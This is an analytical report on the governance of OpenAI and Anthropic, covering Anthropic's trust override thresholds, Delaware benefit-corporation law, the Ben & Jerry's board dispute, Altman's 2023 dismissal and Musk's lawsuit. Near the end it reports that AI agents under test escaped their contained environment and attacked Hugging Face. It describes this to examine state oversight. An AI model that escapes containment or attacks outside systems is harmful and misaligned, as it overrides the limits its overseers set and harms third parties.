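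Two-thirds is harder to reach if the rule counts every eligible vote, because investors who don't return a ballot then count against removal, and many small investors never return one. If the founders split, their share would follow the Class A vote, and removal would need 85% of Class A. Removal would also need 85% of Class A once the founders' share had disappeared. If the threshold excludes the founders' share, they lose their automatic veto, and a broad enough coalition of investors could end the trust over their objections.

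### Whether anyone should be able to overrule a guardian

The argument for an override clause is that the trustees could be wrong. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or fall under the influence of a rival or a government. They could also make an honest mistake, such as blocking a safe model for years while a less careful developer took the lead. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, described the choice of five trustees to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Investors have a strong reason to notice if the trustees prove a poor choice, because the investors lose money. Morley and colleagues add that the trust is an experiment and that its designers wanted a way to correct it.

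A supermajority requirement is supposed to limit the override to clear failures, so a passing dispute over profits shouldn't be enough. The requirement works best when voters have different interests, but stockholders mostly share one, and they would all lose money if the trust halted a valuable model. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. If halting the model reduced that by a tenth, the stockholders would together lose $150 billion, and raising the threshold from 75% to 85% of the votes might not protect the trust from them.

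The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the critics' case before the S-1 came out. Stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the company and its long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the trust agreement. Nobody outside the company knew the voting thresholds for such a change. Critics suspected that a few large investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes to make such changes by themselves.

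The new share classes address that last suspicion, since Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, but they create another. If the 85% rule survives and includes the founders' share, no override can succeed without the founders, two of whom run the company that the trust oversees. The founders' interests differ from an ordinary investor's because their special share earns nothing and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. They might well defend the trust against impatient investors, but they would be much less likely to defend it in a dispute over their own decision to release a model.

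An override clause can also weaken trustees' oversight even if no one uses it. Trustees who expect to lose an override vote may avoid decisions that would provoke one. An outsider who saw no conflict between the trustees and the company could not tell whether the trustees agreed with management or feared being overridden.

Making the guardian impossible to remove would also be risky, especially if the company had a decisive advantage. A handful of people who answer to nobody would choose most of the directors of the most powerful company in the world, and neither the stockholders nor a competitor could correct a bad choice. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, entrenching it would protect the board's independence but not necessarily its judgement about dangerous models.

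OpenAI's arrangement settles the dilemma differently, by letting only the Foundation, as guardian, give up its own power. This protects the Foundation from investors who want to take that power away, but it does little if the Foundation's directors come to share the investors' view, because no other body inside the company can stop them.

One compromise would be to delay a guardian's removal for a period after the vote, such as six months, so that the guardian could use its powers and warn regulators in the meantime. But the delay would have to be longer than the company needs to carry out the disputed decision. The OpenAI Foundation gives California 21 days' notice, which is enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Larkfield's training run takes ninety days, so with a 21-day delay a company could start a run under its guardian's supervision and finish it after the guardian had been removed.

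The table lists the ways to undo each protection under Delaware's default rules and the two companies' published terms. It shows the 2023 version of the stockholder override, with the reported threshold.

| Protection | Who can undo it | Vote | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status, under Delaware's default rule | The board and the stockholders | Board approval, then a majority of the voting stock | Usually at least 10 days before a stockholder meeting |
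| OpenAI Group's mission | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | A charter amendment | 21 days to California's attorney general |
| OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety | The company, possibly without the Foundation's written approval | A charter amendment | 21 days if the change also affects the mission or materially reduces Class N rights |
| The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's own board | Not set in the memorandum | 21 days if it counts as a change of control |
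| The LTBT's power to elect most directors | Trustees and stockholders together, or stockholders alone | Reportedly 85% if stockholders act alone | The trustees get advance notice of some major company actions |
| The LTBT's choice of its designated director | The nominating committee and the employees | Committee refusal, then an employee vote | None reported |
| The founders' 50.1% vote at Anthropic | Nobody has to act | Ends when fewer than three founders remain in their company | 90 days below three founders |

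## Who can enforce a company's mission, and what happened when its guardians acted

Even while a mission remains in a company's charter, someone has to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity, but Delaware's law on public benefit corporations gives the public no right to sue over that promise. Only stockholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose, and few of them have much reason to try. In practice, holding directors to the mission falls mostly to the mission guardians, whose record is short and mixed.

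### Who may sue under Delaware law

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty to together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. For shares traded on a national exchange, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

Going public greatly reduces the amount of stock needed to sue a large AI company's directors. OpenAI has not yet done so, and its threshold is still 2%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at close to $200 billion, so 2% would cost about $15 billion. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would have been $30 billion, but the threshold has been $2 million since its shares began trading in November. A safety charity with one rich donor could now buy enough stock to sue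 Anthropic's directors, but not OpenAI's.

Winning would be much harder. Directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Larkfield is a PBC, and its directors release a model after two weeks of safety tests, although its researchers had asked for eight. If the directors read the researchers' report, had no conflict of interest and could show that some sensible people thought two weeks sufficient, they would probably win. Owning company stock is not by itself a conflict.

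A successful plaintiff would also be unlikely to collect damages. Delaware lets companies protect directors from personal liability for many breaches, including a failure to balance the three interests by directors who have no conflict of interest. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that OpenAI Group's charter includes this protection, which leaves little financial reason to sue. An injunction remains possible, but they found no Delaware decision that explains how directors should weigh profit against the public benefit.

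The public has no claim under these provisions, because under the statute a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue under other laws, but not on the ground that the directors neglected humanity. One practical argument for this restriction is that a duty owed to eight billion people would let any competitor challenge any decision. But the people who can sue are often the ones who profit when directors neglect the mission.

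OpenAI's stricter rule, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues, has the same weakness. A breach would be easier to describe to a judge, but the investors would have gained from it. They can also put pressure on directors more cheaply than by suing. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any twelve months, although the Foundation then picks the replacements.

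### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's was the first. To close its purchase of the ice cream maker in 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

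In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Without the directors' approval, the chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel under another arrangement. At least half a dozen US states then told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though the dispute cannot account for the whole fall because the company had also just published disappointing results.

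In June 2022, Unilever bypassed the directors by settling a lawsuit brought by the licensee, Avi Zinger. The settlement gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued on July 5. Their case looked strong under the merger agreement, which said that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but the deal had already closed and Zinger owned the rights.

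They settled that December. Unilever promised, among other things, to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. By November 2024 they were back in court over whether Unilever had complied with the settlement.

Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream business in December 2025. The new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, leaving only the two corporate appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge the changes.

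### Five days at OpenAI

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, they had much more power than Ben & Jerry's directors had. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole business, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and worries about safety apparently played a part too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that he had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

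Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, heard of the decision only minutes beforehand. It and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The board instead named an outsider as interim chief executive on November 19, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and his colleagues. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back.

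When an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but destroying the company had a serious flaw as a way to make AI safer, because the staff would have carried on the same research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board had no authority. On November 22 the board gave in and Altman returned. All but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

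No court had overruled OpenAI's directors, and nobody had changed their powers. In the earlier example, Larkfield's helpers make a court order effective by refusing to help the company defy it. OpenAI's employees used the same kind of refusal against the directors, who were the lawful guardians of the company's mission.

### A committee that can halt releases

OpenAI's present guardians oversee major model releases through the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that dates to May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). The 2025 restructuring kept it as a committee of the Foundation's board. Under the Delaware attorney general's conditions, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it (Delaware News, 2025).

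The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, welcomes this but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the delays were short and did it little harm.

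Its powers are also less clear than they seem. The agreements with the two attorneys general give it a contractual right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract. A power over releases would not necessarily cover a model that the company is still training or using internally. The models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did so during testing. The wider approval right may cover such cases, depending on how the contract defines safety and security.

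The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Without staff, the committee would have to rely largely on the company for the information it needs to overrule the company's decisions. In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

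The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee in September 2026. He brought technical expertise, having led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critics' assessment of the restructuring's first year.

The overlap would matter most if the company released a model over the committee's objection. The Foundation could presumably sue under the contract or replace the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people who would make that decision also sit on the company's board.

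### Do guardians defeat their own purpose?

Fried and Reiter call the outcome at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI "double trouble", meaning that the guardians endangered or harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee gained permanent rights. At OpenAI, Altman kept his job, while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, went on to found their own companies, neither of which adopted guardians.

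The two professed aims did fail, but the guardians may not have caused everything that followed. Sutskever had doubted Altman for a year before the dismissal, so he might have left anyway. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, reads the Ben & Jerry's case differently and locates the danger in the parent company's largely unchecked power over a subsidiary with a social purpose. On that view, the guardians at Ben & Jerry's had too little power, and the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter favour, an override clause like Anthropic's, would make things worse.

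The sample is also only two firms, which Fried and Reiter acknowledge are the only ones to have had guardians whom investors could not remove. They do not claim that guardians always fail. Even if each firm had only a 50% chance of a public disaster, both would have one a quarter of the time. Fried also discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration arising from one of these conflicts.

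A count of firms misses the occasions when guardians quietly got their way. In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would betray the social mission, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan. With OpenAI's two delayed models, that makes three apparent successes against two failures. There may be other successes, since a parent company has no reason to announce that its subsidiary's directors persuaded it to drop a plan. But all three accounts come from the guardians, and nobody has shown that the delays made either model safer.

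The guardians who succeeded also seem to have demanded less of their opponents. Keeping one plant open or releasing a model later costs money, but it does not threaten the whole business. In both failures, the people the guardians overruled could move the valuable part of the business out of the guardians' reach. Unilever transferred the trademark rights, and OpenAI's staff were ready to take their skills to Microsoft. The record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Fried and Reiter's: guardians are likely to lose a serious fight when their opponents can make such a move.

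### A company that could do without its staff and investors

OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to walk out in 2023 because they did most of the work and a rich company was ready to employ them. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work and employees contributed equally to the rest, losing 700 of 770 employees would reduce the company's output by about 9% instead of 91%. A company with a decisive advantage would also have no rival able to offer its staff comparable models to work on. If it could pay for its own computing power, investors would lose most of their influence too.

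A decision by the guardians to dismiss the chief executive would then be much harder to reverse. That could be good for safety if they were right about the chief executive, but if they were wrong, employees could no longer correct them as they did in 2023.

But the guardians might also find it harder to carry out the dismissal. OpenAI's board removed Altman in a video call, and even people who were furious about it accepted that the board had the authority. On the same day, Microsoft said it looked forward to working with the new leadership. A chief executive who personally controlled the company's AI systems could ignore a dismissal and keep the business running without the staff's consent. The board would have to ask a court to enforce its decision, and the court would need someone able to take the systems away from the chief executive.

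## Charitable-trust duties and the trial of Musk's claims against OpenAI

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, both charity law and corporate law govern its assets. A company's directors and stockholders can usually vote to change its purpose, but a charity's directors have much less freedom to redirect money given for a public purpose. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, relied on this difference when he sued in 2024. His case failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

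### How charity law ties money to a purpose

A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a charitable purpose. In California, creating one requires property, a charitable purpose and a donor who intends to create a trust. Charitable corporations have a similar duty even without a separate trust. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), California's Supreme Court ruled that such a corporation holds all its assets in trust for the purposes stated in its articles of incorporation.

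If donors pay for a polio hospital, its directors can't turn it into a medical school simply because they would rather run one. Under a doctrine called *cy pres*, a court may approve a new purpose if the old one has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, and the new purpose should stay close to what the donors wanted. If polio disappeared, the hospital could probably treat another disease.

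In 2017, OpenAI's founders came to believe that donations would never pay for advanced AI, which sounds like a claim that the original plan was impracticable. They kept the nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary under it, but did not ask a court to approve a new plan. In April 2020 the nonprofit also amended its 2015 founding certificate, as OpenAI (2025) recounted in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The amendment replaced a promise to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" with a promise only to seek to distribute it.

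The state attorney general mainly enforces charitable duties. Donors traditionally could not sue, because they had given the money away and because charities would otherwise face lawsuits from any donor who regretted a gift. The exceptions mostly involve gifts with specific terms. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded in heart and chest surgery, which would pass to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. Someone who gives $100 for a university's general purposes has no such right.

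Musk's gifts fell between the two. Courthouse News reported that no contract or gift document set out any terms, apart from a series of emails. Most of the money also passed through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors legally own the donated money and take only advice from donors on where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any right to sue.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She relied partly on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, which since 2012 has let a donor who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The 1959 edition had excluded donors. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change, so Musk's right to sue was open to challenge on appeal.

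### What Musk gave and what the founders wrote

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter until 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In 2015 he told Sam Altman that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

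By September 2017 the founders were arguing over how to raise more money. Musk told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they committed. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, gave similar assurances. But that November Brockman wrote in his private notes about becoming a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

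The notes are damaging evidence about Brockman's honesty in late 2017, but much weaker evidence of a trust. Musk had made most of his gifts by then, so the assurances could not show what terms he had attached to those gifts.

Musk's own conduct was also awkward for his case. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, and when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

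### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court that August. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, from breach of contract to racketeering. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them and set others aside for a later phase.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case went on. Musk needed to show that he would probably win, but she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She did agree that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit causes irreparable harm, as Local News Matters reported. She offered a fast trial that autumn, but the trial began in April 2026,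 six months after OpenAI completed its restructuring.

Her January 2026 ruling let the main claims go to trial without deciding them. She found enough evidence on each side for a jury to consider whether Musk had attached conditions and when he learned that OpenAI might have broken them.

Days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. He told the court he wanted to focus on holding OpenAI to its charitable mission, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) reported. He also promised not to seek an award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026).

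Two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires giving it back. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, for which he had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of it. Some of his best evidence was a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said he couldn't imagine that donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

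### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and found unanimously that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted the finding, dismissed the claims from the bench and said a short written ruling would follow. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Law360 reported that the jurors had not needed to reach that claim, while Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they had found it late too.

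OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive". He said Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor he could not beat in the market. Savitt's colleague Sarah Eddy had told the jury that Musk gave his money without conditions, which would mean he had no trust to enforce. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

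Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Savitt also said the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", but they never considered whether his gifts carried conditions. They did not find that anyone had taken a charity, either. Their decision does undercut Musk's claim that he had no good reason to suspect a breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023.

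Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Appeals there commonly take a year or more. The judge suggested that he would struggle because the date when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Even if Musk wins the appeal, he will probably get a new trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI breached its charitable trust.

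### Why a gradual change is hard to challenge

A limitation period is the time a plaintiff has to sue. It normally starts at the breach, but under California's discovery rule it can start later, when the plaintiff learns of the breach or should have learned of it. Musk had three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal case on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021.

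| Date | Event | Years before the suit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary | 5.9 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary | 5.4 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | 5.0 |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and says publicly that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | 3.9 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | 1.5 |

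Only the last event falls within the three years. Musk argued that the earlier ones had not revealed how much was changing. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors in the subsidiary "should never expect a profit", yet the cap on their returns was above $250 billion. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this. She twice found Musk's argument strong enough to go to a jury.

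Evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its mission by 2019 supported Musk's claim of breach but made it harder for him to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue. He had even testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that his co-founders were swindling him.

A donor who had sued in March 2019 would have had a different problem, because a judge might well have seen no breach. OpenAI was then a research laboratory with a new subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and whose investors had accepted a limit on their returns. By 2023 the business had become far larger than the charity's founders could have funded with donations, but it was too late to challenge the first steps. A donor can therefore find it almost impossible to defend in court a mission that changes a little each year, because the early changes look harmless and the later ones seem to follow from them.

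Limitation periods are justified because memories fade and people build on arrangements that nobody has challenged. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and staff took jobs there in exchange for shares. Without a deadline, a rival could wait to see whether a company succeeded and sue only if it did, which is what OpenAI accused Musk of doing.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a nonprofit's duties. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he ran a competing for-profit AI company, but most donors would be in a weaker position to sue. Few could afford 21 months of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, and fewer still have emails from the founders about the terms of their gifts. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case.

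Waiting 21 months for a verdict would also be of little use against a company about to gain a decisive advantage.

### What a court could have ordered

Musk asked for up to $134 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, for Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and for OpenAI to become a nonprofit research organisation again (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Gonzalez Rogers would have decided these remedies without the jury. She had been hearing testimony from Musk's damages expert for an hour when the verdict arrived.

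A payment would have been the easiest remedy to carry out, though the amount was debatable. The expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. His gifts made up 29% of the $133 million in donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020, but equaled only 0.3% of what Microsoft invested. OpenAI could have paid even the full sum without being broken up, by handing over shares worth about 16% of the company at its reported value of $852 billion.

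The judge could also have removed Altman and Brockman, but she could not have ordered the staff to keep working without them. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, the employees' threat to leave was enough to reverse the decision.

Turning OpenAI back into a nonprofit would have been much harder. The intellectual property the charity transferred in 2019 predates ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since built its models with investors' money. Trust law generally protects buyers who paid a fair price without knowing of a breach, so the court would have had to ask what each investor knew. Scott's email would have made that defence harder for Microsoft than for an employee who took shares as pay. Dismantling the business could also have hurt the charity, whose largest asset is its stake in the business.

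A complete victory for Musk would not necessarily have made OpenAI's models safer either. The conditions he claimed were about nonprofit status and open source, and publishing a dangerous model's code would make it available to everyone. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept evidence about AI safety out of the trial. She said there might one day be a trial over AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

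An injunction in March 2025 would have avoided having to undo the restructuring, because OpenAI had not yet completed it. But to get one, Musk had to show that he would probably win, and the two sides had not yet exchanged evidence. Brockman's notes came to light only afterwards.

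## How attorneys general supervise OpenAI

Musk had to persuade a judge that a donor may sue over a charity's purpose, but an attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, already has that authority. The people a charity serves are often too many, or too loosely defined, to sue for themselves, so the law lets a public official sue on their behalf. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

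Delaware's attorney general supervises OpenAI because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general has a similar role because the state's charity supervision act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for making sure these nonprofits follow their founding documents. Most other states have relied on laws that apply to any company, such as consumer protection statutes.

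### Bargaining before the restructuring

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans in October 2024. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change it, and in 2025 the company announced a plan that kept the nonprofit in control. During her review, which took more than a year, Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the deal.

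Neither attorney general had to sue. Investors hesitate to put billions into a structure that a state may later ask a judge to undo, so OpenAI had a strong reason to want both offices to promise not to object. The attorneys general had the most influence over the company before they made that promise. Afterward, they needed other ways to supervise it, most of which are in the California Attorney General's October 2025 memorandum.

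| Subject | What the memorandum provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Members of a Foundation committee are available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter or more often if needed | OpenAI must give "timely information", which the memorandum does not define |
| Public reports | OpenAI Group reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No date for the first report and no list of contents |
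| Advance notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California | Training or releasing a model does not require notice |
| Experts | The state can hire experts and charge the Foundation | Only for reviewing transactions that require the 21 days' notice |
| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court decides them | No set penalty |
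| Termination | Both sides must agree in writing | No court has to approve |

Delaware obtained nearly all the same commitments, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two agreements.

The termination rule prevents OpenAI from ending the memorandum on its own once it no longer fears the state. But a future attorney general friendlier to the company could agree to end it, and the public would have no say.

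### What an office could do in 21 days

Suppose the Foundation notifies California that it intends to sell control of OpenAI Group. Bonta's lawyers would first check that the notice contained all the material facts, because an incomplete notice does not count as filed. They could then demand more documents and hire a valuation expert at the Foundation's expense. If they objected to what they found, they could ask the court in San Francisco for a temporary restraining order before the sale closed.

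Twenty-one days is too short to evaluate the sale properly. Jennings's review took 384 days, and she had outside help. The 21 days are useful mainly for getting a case before a judge, who could then freeze the sale while the state investigated. To get the freeze, the state would normally need some early evidence that the sale was unlawful, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence.

The completeness rule could give California more time. If OpenAI left out a side agreement with a buyer, California could argue that the 21 days had never begun. OpenAI might disagree, and the court would have to settle that question too. But the memorandum gives California notice of a deal but no veto over it, so if the state does nothing, the Foundation can go ahead on the twenty-second day.

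OpenAI could also gain a decisive advantage without doing anything on the list. It could train a far more capable model and use it internally while keeping the same owners, mission and headquarters. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, but not about the models the committee reviews.

### What follows a breach

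Because the memorandum sets no penalty, the state would have to ask a judge for a remedy suited to the breach. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, the judge could order the company to publish it and hold it in contempt if it refused. Damages would make little sense, because the state would have lost no money.

A sale of control without notice would be more serious and much harder to remedy. The judge might try to reverse it, but by then the buyer could have paid, combined the two businesses and copied the models. Musk's request to undo OpenAI's restructuring raised the same difficulty.

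Bonta's one larger threat is to challenge the restructuring itself under charity law. He promised not to object to it on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. The threat is credible only for a grave deception, because few judges would dismantle a company over a late report or a missed meeting.

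### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to contain them. Hundreds of AI agents escaped and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face raised the alarm, and it told the public on July 21.

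According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The restructuring agreements were meant to govern safety decisions like these, but they did not require OpenAI to notify California or Delaware of them. It is unclear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warning signs.

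States without a special role in supervising OpenAI reacted first. In early August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to the company about the incident (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told it to stop only the tests that prompt models to attempt complex attacks, and only until it could show that it had them under control. Such a letter has no force until a court backs it. Alabama followed up with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* contrasts this with the letter, which had asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Employees who expect a state to collect their names may be slower to speak up, even if the state means to protect them.

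California opened its own investigation in September and announced a subpoena on October 1, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

### *People v. OpenAI*

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, one on public nuisance and the other on unfair competition, neither of which is a charity law. A public nuisance is traditionally an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or clean water. The state's unfair competition law covers unlawful,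 unfair and deceptive business practices.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested under strict control. To rule on the nuisance claim, a judge will have to decide whether a doctrine developed for cases about blocked roads and foul water covers how a company tests software. The deception claim is more conventional because it concerns whether OpenAI's public statements matched its conduct.

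California's attorney general wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also seeks civil penalties. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 escapes by OpenAI's agents counted as one, the company would owe at most $200,000, a trivial amount for a business of its size. If a judge instead counted each misled customer, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion.

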